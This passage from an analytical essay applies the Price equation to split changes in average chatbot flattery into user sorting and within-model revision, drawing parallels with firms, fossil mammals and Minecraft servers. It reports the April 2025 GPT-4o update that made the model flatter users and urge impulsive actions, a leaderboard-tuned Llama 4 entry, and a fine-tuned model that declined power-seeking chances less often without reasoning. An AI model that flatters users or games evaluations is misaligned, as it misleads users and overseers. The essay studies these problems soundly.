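measured rate = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1) × true rate

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the judge overstates every true rate below 75% and understates every rate above it. In the example, the measured mean falls from 55.2% to 52.2% instead of from 42% to 37%. The constant 1 − b cancels out of both terms, but each is multiplied by 0.6, so the measured sorting term is +0.024 and the measured within-lineage term is −0.054.

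Dividing by 0.6 restores the true values, and the analyst must divide the standard errors by 0.6 too. The analyst must estimate a and b from answers that people have labelled. With 100 flattering and 100 other answers, the factor of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.055, which adds an uncertainty of about 9% to each term. If the judge's error rates differ between families, for instance because one family's flattery is subtler, the correction fails and each family needs its own labelled answers.

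### Bounds for missing usage

Some of the use is often missing altogether. Let u be the fraction of use that the analyst cannot observe, and m the usage-weighted mean for the rest. If the trait lies between 0 and 1, the missing part adds between 0 and u to the overall mean, so

(1 − u)·m ≤ z̄ ≤ (1 − u)·m + u

The interval has width u. Suppose the three families make up 90% of a market in both periods, so u is 0.1. The initial mean then lies between 0.378 and 0.478, and the final mean between 0.333 and 0.433. The change in the mean could be anything from −0.145 to +0.055, so the analyst no longer knows its direction. The sign of the sorting term is also unknown. The observed families contribute 0.9 × 0.04 = +0.036, but the hidden users could all have moved from a model that never flatters to one that always does, or the reverse. The term therefore lies between −0.064 and +0.136.

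These limits require no assumptions about the hidden models. If the analyst has good reason to think that they, like the observed models, flatter on 20% to 60% of prompts, the interval for each mean narrows to a width of 0.04. The change then lies between −0.085 and −0.005, so the analyst can say that average flattery fell.

Such assumptions cannot make up for observing only 1% of the market. With u = 0.99 and an observed mean of 0.37, the overall mean lies between 0.004 and 0.994. Assuming that hidden models flatter on 20% to 60% of prompts narrows this to between 0.20 and 0.60, but nearly all of that information comes from the assumption. The observed fall of five points lowers the market's mean by 0.0005.

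A random 1% of all requests would closely match the market's mix of models. A marketplace such as OpenRouter handles roughly 1% to 2% of the market, by the estimates in the previous section, but its customers chose to be there and may use different models from everyone else. Having trillions of tokens of data does not correct for that difference. A decomposition of such data can be exact for the platform, and its results should be labelled as results for that platform.

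### One long interval or many short ones

Long intervals between measurements can hide revisions. Suppose model family D enters the market with 30% of use and flatters users on 50% of prompts, while the established families average 35.7% throughout. Its developer then cuts its rate to 30% before the year ends. Quarterly comparisons show an entry term of +0.043 and, later, a revision term of −0.060. A comparison of the two year-ends shows only an entry term of −0.017, because D had no score at the first year-end. Similarly, if a family disappears before the end of the year, the year-end comparison includes its revisions in the exit term. It omits any family that both enters and leaves between the two dates.

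The problem gets worse over longer intervals, because newcomers gain share over time, as they did among American factories. This can happen faster in AI markets. Aubakirova and colleagues report that several new open-weight models on OpenRouter reached production-scale use within weeks of release.

Short intervals also have a drawback, which economists call chain drift. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, illustrates it with a shop that sells two products. The shop halves the price of one product for a single period, and sales of it jump from 10 units to 5,000. When the price returns to normal, shoppers buy only one unit because they have stocked up, and in the last period they buy 10 again. Prices and sales are then back where they began, but a chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.872, as if prices had risen by 87%. This index weights each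 price change by the previous period's quantities and multiplies the results together. Even the chained Fisher index, one of the formulas that economists recommend, ends 2% too low.

The same can happen to the terms of a decomposition. In this hypothetical market, A flatters on 20% of prompts throughout, while B starts with a flattery rate of 60% and a 30% share of use.

| Step | B's share | B's flattery rate | Sorting | Within-lineage |
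|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users move to B | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.08 | 0 |
| B's developer cuts flattery | 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Users move back to A | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0 |
| B's developer undoes the cut | 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Sum of the four steps | | | +0.04 | −0.04 |

Comparing the start directly with the end gives zero for both terms. The chained sums give +0.04 and −0.04, and each repetition of the cycle adds the same amounts again. Midpoint weights do not help, because only one thing changes in each step, so every formula gives the same result.

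Economists treat chain drift as an error, since a price index should return to its starting level when prices do. Here, though, the chained terms correctly record what happened. Users joined B when it flattered a lot and left when it flattered less, so their joining raised average flattery by more than their leaving lowered it. The +0.04 is not evidence of a lasting shift toward flattering models.

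Measurement error can produce drift too, if shares and flattery rates come from the same log and double-counted requests push them in opposite directions. Suppose there are three families, and in each the daily errors have standard deviations of 0.01 for the share and 0.03 for the rate, with a correlation of −0.5 between them. The standard formula then adds an average of 0.00045 a day to the sorting term and subtracts the same amount from the within-lineage term. This is negligible for one comparison but adds up to 0.16 over a year of daily steps. Midpoint weights do remove this kind of drift if the errors are independent from day to day.

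A test that Diewert credits to the economist Walsh reveals drift from either source. The analyst adds an extra last period that copies the first, computes the terms for that step, and checks whether each chained sum returns to zero. With midpoint weights and no entry or exit, this is the same as subtracting the direct term from the chained one. Chaining is safest when shares and traits follow smooth trends, and it misleads most when they move up and down. For chatbots, a reasonable compromise is to publish monthly or quarterly steps next to one direct comparison for the whole period. Daily steps seem worthwhile only around a release.

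### Signs of a faulty result

Testing unchanged models twice can catch many errors. Kaplan did this for every model and compared the two sets of answers. For one trait, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. An analyst can test all the families twice in the same week and run the decomposition on the two rounds with the real shares. The within-lineage term should then be zero, give or take its standard error.

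| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The terms do not add up to the change in the mean | The table omits a family or counts one twice | The totals of the share columns |
| The within-lineage term jumps on the day the scoring method changed | The new judge is stricter or more lenient | The new judge's scores for the old answers |
| All scores shift by a similar amount, with no releases | Test settings or servers changed | A second test of an open-weight model whose files have not changed |
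| The sorting term jumps with no launch, price change or new default | The platform or a developer counts tokens differently | Shares measured in requests |
| One family vanishes as another appears with a similar share and score | A model has a new name | The developer's release notes |
| A term changes sign under another formula | Shares and traits both changed a lot | Shorter intervals |
| A term changes sign under another family definition | One doubtful successor carries the result | The results with and without that link |
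| Chained and direct terms disagree | Shares and traits moved in a cycle, or their errors are correlated | Midpoint weights, then the order of events |

Kaplan's measurements of one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between rented servers, so a within-lineage change of that size may need a second test on the same machine.

An estimate of within-lineage change can be wrong without anything in the results showing it. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was either all correct or three-quarters harmful, then tested how often each copy declined chances to gain resources or influence it did not need. The two copies differed by about one percentage point with reasoning switched on, which is within the noise, but the copy trained on harmful advice declined 30 percentage points less often with reasoning switched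 off. An analyst who tested only with reasoning on would report almost no within-lineage change, even if most users had reasoning switched off.

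## Results of the same method for firms, animals and online communities

Economists and biologists have applied these formulas to decades of data on firms and animals. The two main terms were often large and opposite in sign, and their relative sizes depended on the trait, the period and the unit.

### Opposite terms behind small changes

Labour's share is the part of a firm's value added (its sales minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs) that it pays to its workers. In American manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by about 16 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. Firms could have started paying their workers a smaller share, or business could have moved to firms that already did. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, applying Melitz and Polanec's formula over five-year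 periods.

Most of the fall in the labour share came from business moving between surviving firms, which contributed −13.2 points. The unweighted average of those firms' labour shares fell by only 2.9 points. Firms that closed and firms that opened tended to have high labour shares, so the effects of exit (−5.1) and entry (+5.2) almost cancelled out.

Outside manufacturing, the researchers had no value-added figures for individual firms, so they used payroll as a percentage of sales. The table gives the results on that measure for all six sectors, in percentage points.

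| Sector | Plain average of survivors | Reallocation among survivors | Exit | Entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.71 | −4.54 | −4.94 | +4.46 | −6.73 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.39 | −5.44 | −1.10 | +1.29 | −0.85 |
| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.66 | −4.59 | −1.97 | +1.82 | −0.08 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.73 | −0.76 | +1.57 | −2.30 | +0.23 |
| Utilities and transport, 1992–2012 | +0.37 | −3.25 | +0.36 | +0.69 | −1.83 |
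| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.92 | −0.75 | −2.89 | +1.98 | +3.25 |

In wholesale, the overall ratio barely changed in thirty years. The average surviving firm's ratio rose by 4.7 points, but reallocation lowered the overall ratio by 4.6 points. These two effects had opposite signs in five of the six sectors.

Autor and his co-authors' theory predicts this. When competition gets tougher, each firm must accept a lower profit margin, which raises its labour share. But customers also move to the most productive firms, which have high margins and low labour shares. If enough customers move, the overall labour share falls even though it rises at the typical firm.

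The balance also changed from one period to the next. In manufacturing, surviving firms' unweighted average labour share of value added fell by 3.1 points from 2002 to 2007, twice the contribution of reallocation. Over the next five years, that average rose by 2.6 points while reallocation lowered labour's share by the same amount, and the total change was −0.1 points.

Fossil mammals provide another case of terms with opposite signs. About 56 million years ago, during a short and intense period of global warming, the mammals of what is now Wyoming became smaller on average. *The extended Price equation quantifies species selection on mammalian body size* (Rankin, Fox and colleagues, 2015) divides this change into selection among the resident species, change within their lineages, and immigration, which corresponds to the entry term. Average size fell because lineages shrank and small species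 moved in, even though selection among the residents strongly favoured larger species.

The length of the period may matter here too. According to Scientific American's *Hot Fossil Mammals May Offer a Glimpse of Nature's Future*, Rankin and his co-authors think that climate's influence appears within species over very short periods, and that over longer ones the extinction of species and the formation of new ones matter more. A review, *Approaches to Macroevolution*, concludes that studies using the Price equation support a significant but not exclusive role for selection among species. It adds that these studies measure such selection only in a broad sense and don't test the role of particular traits.

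Selection mattered much less in the wild Soay sheep of St Kilda, in Scotland, which have been getting smaller for decades. *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda* (Ozgul, Tuljapurkar and colleagues, 2009) used a version of the Price equation that tracks the animals' ages. It found that selection explained little of the trend, even though weight is heritable, and that most of it came from the environment. Winters had become milder, so lambs no longer had to grow as fast to survive their first year. Ewes that bred young also had small lambs, which offset the advantage of being large.

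### Units, measures and formulas

Two similar measures of a trait can give different breakdowns of the same change. Autor and colleagues repeated their manufacturing analysis with total compensation, which adds benefits such as health insurance to payroll. For 2002 to 2007, the total change is nearly the same under both measures, but the sizes of its components differ.

| Share of value added, 2002–2007 | Plain average of survivors | Reallocation among survivors | Exit and entry | Total |
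|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | −3.06 | −1.53 | +0.11 | −4.48 |
| Compensation | +1.26 | −6.21 | +0.35 | −4.60 |

On the first measure, most of the fall in labour's share took place inside firms. On the second, labour's share rose at the average surviving firm, and reallocation more than accounts for the fall. Average flattery could likewise fall on two different scores, with users causing the fall on one and developers causing it on the other. The two measures of labour's share give much closer results over the full thirty years, with reallocation contributing −13.2 points for payroll and −18.7 for compensation.

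The results also depend on the formula. The plain average counts a small workshop as much as a car maker, the same weakness shown in the two-family chatbot example. When Autor and colleagues tried older formulas that weight each firm's change by its size, they still found a large role for reallocation, but change within firms, mainly the larger ones, became more important. They also found that the interaction term was sizeable and seemed sensitive to outliers, because it multiplies two differences.

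Some of the movement between firms was movement between industries. For compensation, shifts between industries account for 2.9 points of the 18.5-point fall, and reallocation between firms in the same industry accounts for 10.3. The remaining 5.3 points come from changes within industries in the plain averages and from firms' exit and entry there.

The choice of unit has an even larger effect in a study of markups. A markup is a product's price divided by its marginal cost, the cost of making one more of it. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated markups for publicly traded American firms. The sales-weighted average rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, or from 21% to 61% above marginal cost. The median did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5.

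The study used the FHK formula to split the rise in the average markup year by year, then added up the results. With firms as the units, sales moving to high-markup firms accounted for about two thirds of the rise. Nearly all of it occurred within sectors when sectors were the units. The sector figures for the three decades from 1986 to 2016 add up to a rise of 0.30, of which 0.28 occurred within sectors and less than 0.03 came from shifts between them.

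Both results are correct, because most of the movement was from one firm to another in the same sector. This movement counts as sorting when firms are the units, but is included in the within term when sectors are. Similarly, if chatbots are grouped by developer instead of by model, movement between one developer's models is included in the within term.

The length of the steps affects the interaction term. It was practically zero in the yearly steps for firms, but in the ten-year steps for sectors it reached 0.041 in the first decade, half of that decade's total rise of 0.083. The choice of weights also affects the results. When De Loecker and colleagues weighted firms by their costs instead of their sales, the average markup was lower and rose less.

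### The dispute over dropped data

The markup study became a leading piece of evidence that American firms face less competition than they used to. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title, tried to reproduce it and found that its code dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article had not mentioned. The code excluded a firm in any year when the database lacked a figure for its capital or its selling, general and administrative expenses.

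Only the second restriction, which dropped observations without a separate figure for these expenses, changed the results. Accounting rules do not require firms to list the expenses separately, and large companies such as Ford, Delta and UPS have not always done so. The dropped observations tended to have lower markups, and the gap widened over time, so removing them raised the average by more each year.

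With the missing observations restored, the average markup rises slowly until 2008 and then sharply, ending close to the original figure. But almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance, and Benkard and colleagues trace much of the increase there to bookkeeping. The database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as a cost. The markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, calculated this way, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

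The decomposition also changed. In the full sample without finance, the within-firm term is negative, so the typical firm's markup fell. Reallocation toward high-markup firms is still positive and more than offsets that fall. De Loecker and his co-authors had interpreted their positive within-firm term as a sign of growing pricing power. Benkard and colleagues point out that, by the same logic, the negative term would mean existing firms had lost pricing power.

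De Loecker and his co-authors replied that the new findings came entirely from outliers in the pharmaceutical industry, such as small firms with very low sales. Benkard and colleagues argue that this reply removed only the pharmaceutical firms with low markups and kept those with extremely high ones. When they removed the whole industry, their results changed little, which convincingly answers the narrow claim that the findings depend on it. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still hold that markups have risen, largely because of reallocation.

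Both sides find reallocation toward high-markup firms but disagree about change within firms. One reason may be how researchers calculate markups. They multiply each firm's ratio of sales to costs by an estimate of how strongly output responds to inputs, using the same estimate for every firm in a sector in a given year. About half of the difference between the two samples came from this multiplier. An error in it raises or lowers the markups of all firms in a sector together, much as a stricter judge shifts all chatbots' flattery scores, so most of the error would end up in the within term.

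For chatbots, the most likely form of this mistake is dropping models that have no trait score. If those models flatter less than the others, and the gap grows over time, leaving them out creates a false upward trend in flattery. The bounds for missing usage in the previous section would at least show how large the error could be.

### Productivity and what customers reward

For productivity, change within firms usually matters more than it does for labour's share. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, compared manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that productivity grew mainly because individual firms became more productive, and less because business shifted toward the more productive firms. In the Slovenian figures, too, reallocation added at most about a quarter as much as surviving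 firms' growth.

This is surprising if markets reward efficiency. Part of the explanation is that customers see a factory's product and its price, but not how efficient the factory is. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American industries with nearly uniform products, such as concrete, bread and sugar. They knew both quantities and prices, so they could separate physical productivity (the amount a plant makes from its inputs) from revenue productivity (the value of what it sells).

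Efficient plants tended to charge less, so the sorting term can be positive when productivity is measured in output and negative when it is measured in revenue. Suppose bakery A makes 10 loaves per hour of work and sells them for $1.00 each, while bakery B makes 8 and sells them for $1.50 each. A earns $10 an hour and B earns $12. If a tenth of all working hours moves from B to A, the sorting term is 0.10 × (10 − 8) = +0.2 loaves an hour in output, but 0.10 × (10 − 12) = −$0.20 an hour in revenue. An economist with only the sales figures would wrongly conclude that work was moving to the less productive bakery.

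Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson concluded that markets select plants for profitability, which depends on both efficiency and demand, and that demand affected survival more than efficiency did. They also found that young plants charge less than established ones, so studies based on revenue underestimate how efficient new plants are and how much entry adds to productivity. Autor and colleagues mention low prices as a likely reason why new firms have high labour shares, since a firm that charges less to win customers has less revenue relative to its wages.

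AI developers compete on price too. If family A halves its price and its customers then use 50% more of it, A's token count rises by half but its revenue falls by a quarter. With revenue as the weight, the sorting term would show a shift away from A's behaviour even though people were encountering more of it.

### Rules on Minecraft servers

The closest case to chatbots may be online communities on servers for the video game Minecraft. Like chatbots, these servers are digital services that compete for users, and their operators can change them at any time, for example by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules. In *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) collected data from 370,000 servers between November 2014 and November 2016 and analysed about 15,000 of them. They sorted the governance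 plugins into four types: administration, information, communication and the economy.

Here a server corresponds to a model family. Its trait is the fraction of its rules that belong to one type, its usage share is based on its number of players, and the usage-weighted mean measures how much of that rule type players encounter. For administrative rules, which give operators more control over players, the selection term was positive because servers with a larger fraction of these rules gained players relative to others. The other term was negative because operators tended to reduce that fraction. Information rules also had a positive selection term. For communication and economic rules, neither term differed clearly from zero.

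The signs of the terms are more reliable than their sizes because Zhong and colleagues estimated the terms instead of calculating them. They fitted a straight line through 23 points in time, using the slope (0.117 for administrative rules) as the strength of selection and the intercept (−3.602) as everything else. The slope must be multiplied by the variance among servers before it can be compared with the intercept. They also treated both forces as constant for two years. With each server's size and rules at every date, the Price equation would have given both terms exactly for every step.

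The derivation also assumes that changes in a server's rules are unrelated to its growth. This sets the interaction term to zero, which would have been wrong for the three-family chatbot market.

Zhong and colleagues call the second term "stochastic", but it includes deliberate decisions by the people who run the servers. In a study of chatbots, that label would describe a developer's decision to retrain a model as random. The researchers also excluded about 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, although early failures are some of the best evidence of what players reject.

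### Few developers and fast turnover

Averages over many firms are fairly steady because the firms' separate changes partly cancel out. If a thousand equally large firms each change a trait by a random amount with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the within term has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With five equally large chatbot families, it is 4.5 points. A single release can therefore determine whether the term is positive or negative, and one year's result is little help in predicting the next.

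A developer can also change a trait far faster than a manufacturer or a flock of sheep can, so large within-lineage terms are more likely for the traits developers work on. But customers can switch chatbots quickly too, and sorting can dominate for decades, as it did for labour's share. It is therefore hard to guess in advance how much sorting and model revision each contribute to changes in flattery.

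Turnover also limits the comparison. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they lengthened their intervals from 5 to 15 years, but they could do this only because enough firms survived that long. AI developers retire versions so quickly that almost no closed versions would last through a five-year interval, although a comparison over that period could still follow developers.

There is also little reason to expect the effects of entry and exit to cancel out for AI as they did in American manufacturing. Manufacturing firms that opened and those that closed both tended to have high labour shares, so openings raised the average and closures lowered it. AI developers often replace a version with one designed to behave differently, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5. If each version counts as a separate lineage and the sycophancy of the rest of the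 market falls between theirs, removing the old version and adding the new one both lower average sycophancy.

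## What the two terms say about causes

The terms of the Price equation add up to the right total for any data, even meaningless data. In the three-family market, average flattery fell from 42% to 37%. Suppose an analyst mistakenly swaps the second-period records of A and B. "A" then keeps 50% of use while its flattery rate rises from 40% to 45%, and "B" keeps 30% while its rate falls from 60% to 35%. The sorting term is zero and the within-lineage term is −0.05, so their sum is still the true change. As Frank points out, the equation holds even if the analyst assigns descendants to ancestors arbitrarily.

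An exact result is therefore no evidence that chatbots evolve in a Darwinian way. It would be just as exact if every user picked a chatbot at random, or if engineers had planned every change. The growth factors aren't evidence of this either. The analyst calculates them from the shares afterwards, so saying that flattering families spread because they had high fitness only repeats that they spread.

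### The dispute over causal readings

The evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen has made this objection most forcefully. In a passage that Frank quotes, he and his colleagues compare the Price equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but useless. They also object to the word "covariance", which in other sciences is usually part of a probabilistic model that can be wrong.

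They hold that relying on the equation has led to real mistakes. The biologist David Queller had used it to argue that a theory of altruism based on selection between groups is equivalent to one based on the benefits of helping relatives. In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), van Veelen, García and colleagues tried a simple model and found that the result did not hold. *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* answers them by analysing their model in the way Queller intended. A later paper by van Veelen, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, favours adding explicit terms for interactions over keeping a simple rule whose costs and benefits are regression slopes that change with the make-up of the population.

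Frank, who had called the equation a tautology in 1995, replies that whether it can predict the next generation depends on the assumptions the analyst supplies. With the same assumptions as a standard genetic model, it gives the same predictions. He also considers a covariance over a whole population as legitimate as one from a sample, and Price had stated that he meant whole populations. This is a good defence of the equation, but it does not justify reading a cause into the sorting term without further assumptions, and Frank does not claim that it does.

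The complaint about slopes matters for chatbots because the slope of growth on flattery depends on which chatbots are available as well as on what users want. Suppose users like some flattery but not too much, and three chatbot families flatter on 20%, 40% and 60% of prompts. Their shares go from 25%, 50% and 25% to 15%, 70% and 15%. The sorting term is zero, although flattery caused every change in share. With only the first two families in the market, the same taste would have produced a positive term, and with only the last two, a negative one.

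### Removing one cause at a time

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, the philosophers Okasha and Otsuka ask what would have happened if one of the two processes had been absent. Without revisions, average flattery in the three-family market would have ended at 46% instead of 37%, so the revisions lowered it by 9 points. Without changes in share, it would have ended at 35%, so the movement of users raised it by 2 points. These effects add up to −7 points, but the actual change was −5. The sum counts the interaction term of −2 points twice, because removing either process also removes the interaction. Effects measured this way add up to the total change only if the two causes do not interact.

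The calculation also needs a causal assumption. Okasha and Otsuka state that to remove selection while holding everything else fixed, one must assume that an individual's reproductive success does not influence its traits or how they change in transmission. They consider this realistic in biology, but it is often false for chatbots, because a developer may revise a model in response to users leaving or arriving.

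Suppose B's developer cut flattery only because the new users complained about it. If nobody had moved to B, the cut would not have happened, and average flattery would have been

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.395

The movement of users then lowered flattery by 2.5 points instead of raising it by 2. The two stories have the same shares and flattery rates and differ only in their assumption about why B's developer acted.

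To say what would have happened if a retired family such as C had kept its users, the analyst must also guess how its flattery rate would have changed. Price set the change to zero for individuals without descendants. Okasha and Otsuka prefer to use the change that would have occurred, which nobody can observe.

### Sorting without selection

Even if developers ignore their user numbers, a family may grow because it is cheap or capable, and its flattery may spread with it. Okasha and Otsuka call this a common cause, meaning that something else produces both the growth and the trait, or at least is correlated with both.

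If the analyst can measure the other attribute, a regression can separate the two. Let y be a family's capability, and suppose that its growth factor w depends on both capability and flattery z, with slopes b₁ for flattery and b₂ for capability. Frank shows that the sorting term then splits into

Cov(w, z) = b₁·Var(z) + b₂·Cov(y, z)

The first part is the direct association with flattery, and the second comes from capability's covariance with flattery. In a hypothetical market with many families, the variance of flattery is 0.0196 and the sorting term is +0.04. Capability has a standard deviation of one and a covariance of 0.07 with flattery. If the regression gives slopes of 0.25 for flattery and 0.5 for capability, the first part is about +0.005 and the second is +0.035. In this example, users moved toward flattering chatbots mostly because those chatbots were more capable.

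An analyst would run this regression with one row for each family in each period, weighting families by initial share and including price, capability and default status. The regression needs many rows, because with only three families and two attributes it fits perfectly whether or not those attributes affect growth. Prices can also mislead, because a developer that is losing users may cut its price, and low prices then appear to cause slow growth. The regression also cannot correct for a distribution deal that nobody recorded.

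### Tastes without prices or defaults

Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems. On LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed, randomly chosen models, and vote for the better answer. Price, brand and default settings cannot affect the vote. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate how much people value a model's benchmark scores and the length, format and tone of its answers.

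On average, voters slightly preferred a positive tone, which included phrases like "insightful question", to a neutral one. Caoui estimates that when two answers are otherwise equal, a voter with average tastes picks a positive one over a neutral one about 51% of the time, and picks one from a model that scores ten points higher on a 100-point index of benchmark results about 58% of the time. Voters disliked a negative or tentative tone more than they liked a positive one.

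| Difference between two otherwise equal answers | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Ten more points on the benchmark index | 58% |
| Includes a table | 55% |
| Positive instead of neutral tone | 51% |
| Tentative instead of neutral wording | 45% |
| Negative instead of neutral tone | 42% |

If people chose chatbots the way they vote, a model family that was always upbeat would gain little from its tone. If it and a neutral rival each started with half the market, it would take just over one percentage point from the rival. A ten-point advantage in capability would shift about eight percentage points of the market to the more capable family, and that family's tone would become more common as a result.

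Users' tastes also vary widely around the average. The estimated spread of tastes for a positive tone is eight times the average taste, which implies that about 45% of users prefer a neutral tone. Every user could therefore choose between an upbeat model family and a sober one based on tone, while the mean hardly changed and the sorting term stayed near zero.

For coding, Caoui attributes 71% of users' welfare gain from newer models to better core capabilities. For practical guidance, Caoui attributes 44% to 47% of the gain to better tone, readability and formatting. Selection on style is therefore more plausible in practical guidance than in coding.

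These are estimates of taste for single answers, and a positive tone is not the same as sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disfavoured the chatbot that took their side more. LMArena's users are unusually technical, most conversations have one turn, and users can switch models freely. The website assigns models at random but not tones, so voters may have liked something else about the upbeat answers. When Caoui allowed tastes to vary with the prompt, the estimated average taste for a positive tone fell by more than two thirds.

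### Tests with real users

When a model family suddenly becomes cheaper, becomes unavailable or is discontinued for reasons unrelated to flattery, the analyst could observe which other families its users treat as substitutes. Blind votes cannot provide this evidence.

Suppose model family C, which flatters on 20% of prompts, is retired. A flatters on 35% and has 30% of all use, while B flatters on 45% and has 50%. If flattery did not matter and A and B were otherwise equally attractive to C's users, those users would split in proportion to existing use, with 37.5% going to A and 62.5% to B. If 60% went to A instead, they would seem to prefer the less flattering family. But A might also resemble C in price or style, which could explain the choice, so the analyst would need several retirements with different combinations of attributes. The analyst also has to exclude users whom the provider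 moves to a successor by default, because they did not choose their new model.

Outages are useful because they are sudden and short. People who have to try a rival for a day can then decide whether to return. If two rivals are equally capable, and people who tried the less flattering one are more likely to return, flattery probably helps to keep users. But one day may be too short for anyone to notice the difference.

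A price cut instead attracts users, and the resulting sorting term measures how far a trait can spread without selection on it. The analyst can also check where the new users came from. If a flattering family draws disproportionately from other flattering families, users seem to regard these families as close substitutes.

In the most convincing test, a developer would randomly assign users to two versions that differ only in how much they flatter, then compare how many people in each group still use the product months later. Developers already run randomized tests, called A/B tests, on new versions, but those versions usually differ in many ways at once. The results influence which version everyone gets, so the within-lineage term includes selection.

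### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days and then explained how this had happened.

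OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when developers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

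In review, the finished candidate generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

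By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

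A decomposition would put the whole episode under the within-lineage term, as a rise and then an equal fall. A comparison of 1 April with 1 May would show neither. Yet users' approval had shaped the model twice, through the ratings in training and then through the A/B test. Nobody at OpenAI describes sycophancy as a goal, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI selected for approval, and sycophancy increased with it, much as flattery can spread alongside capability in the market.

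Public votes can have a similar role. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot on LMArena that it had optimised for that ranking, and that the ordinary version did much worse. The same article describes experiments in which a developer could gain around 100 points by entering ten near-identical variants. Most of that gain must be luck, and selection has almost no variation to act on, so picking the highest score changes the ranking but not the model's behaviour.

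### Splitting a revision into choice and direction

The nested Price equation can separate these processes if the developer keeps records of the candidates it rejected. Let z be the flattery rate of the current version, ȳ the average rate of all candidates for the next one, and y* the rate of the candidate that the developer launches. The revision then splits into

Δz = (ȳ − z) + (y* − ȳ)

The first bracket is the directed part, the distance between the current version and the average candidate. The second is the effect of choosing among candidates. It is itself a sorting term, because each of K candidates starts with a weight of 1/K and the launched one ends with a weight of 1.

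Suppose the current version flatters on 40% of prompts and four candidates flatter on 38%, 42%, 46% and 54%, an average of 45%. If the developer launches the last one, the directed part of the change is 5 percentage points (from 40% to 45%) and the choice of candidate adds 9 (from 45% to 54%). If the model family has half of all use at the end of the period, these contribute 2.5 and 4.5 points to the change in the usage-weighted mean. Public data would show only their sum, 7 points.

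Neither a large second bracket nor a sorting term in the market proves that users selected for flattery. The developer may have launched the fourth candidate because it wrote better code. To find out, an analyst would need each candidate's flattery score, capability scores and A/B results, along with the reasons for each launch decision. The data would have to cover many launches, because one launch cannot show whether high approval made a candidate more likely to win.

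The directed part can also include selection at a lower level. In April 2025, the ratings in the reward signal probably made all the later candidates more flattering, so their effect would appear in the first bracket. But within training, this effect came from selection among answers. Soubki and colleagues analysed the training of their small model in the same way. An analyst could add this level to the equation with logs of the sampled answers and the reward each answer received from each signal.

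The effects of individual changes also may not sum to their combined effect. OpenAI tested the changes separately and missed the effect of the combination. If two changes each raise flattery by two points alone but by ten points together, the total does not determine how much of the increase is due to each.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt that correspond closely to the terms above. In its model, the best behaviour suddenly changes from 0.40 to 0.60. One lineage already has the new behaviour but makes up only one in 10,000 of the population. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours are fixed and the better lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under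 agent-directed evolution, that lineage first generates variants of itself, keeps the best and then learns.

They measure how long it takes to eliminate 99% of the growth that the population loses by behaving badly.

| Mechanism | Average number of generations | Where the change would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | Sorting |
| Lamarckian | 22 | Almost entirely within-lineage |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | Almost entirely within-lineage |
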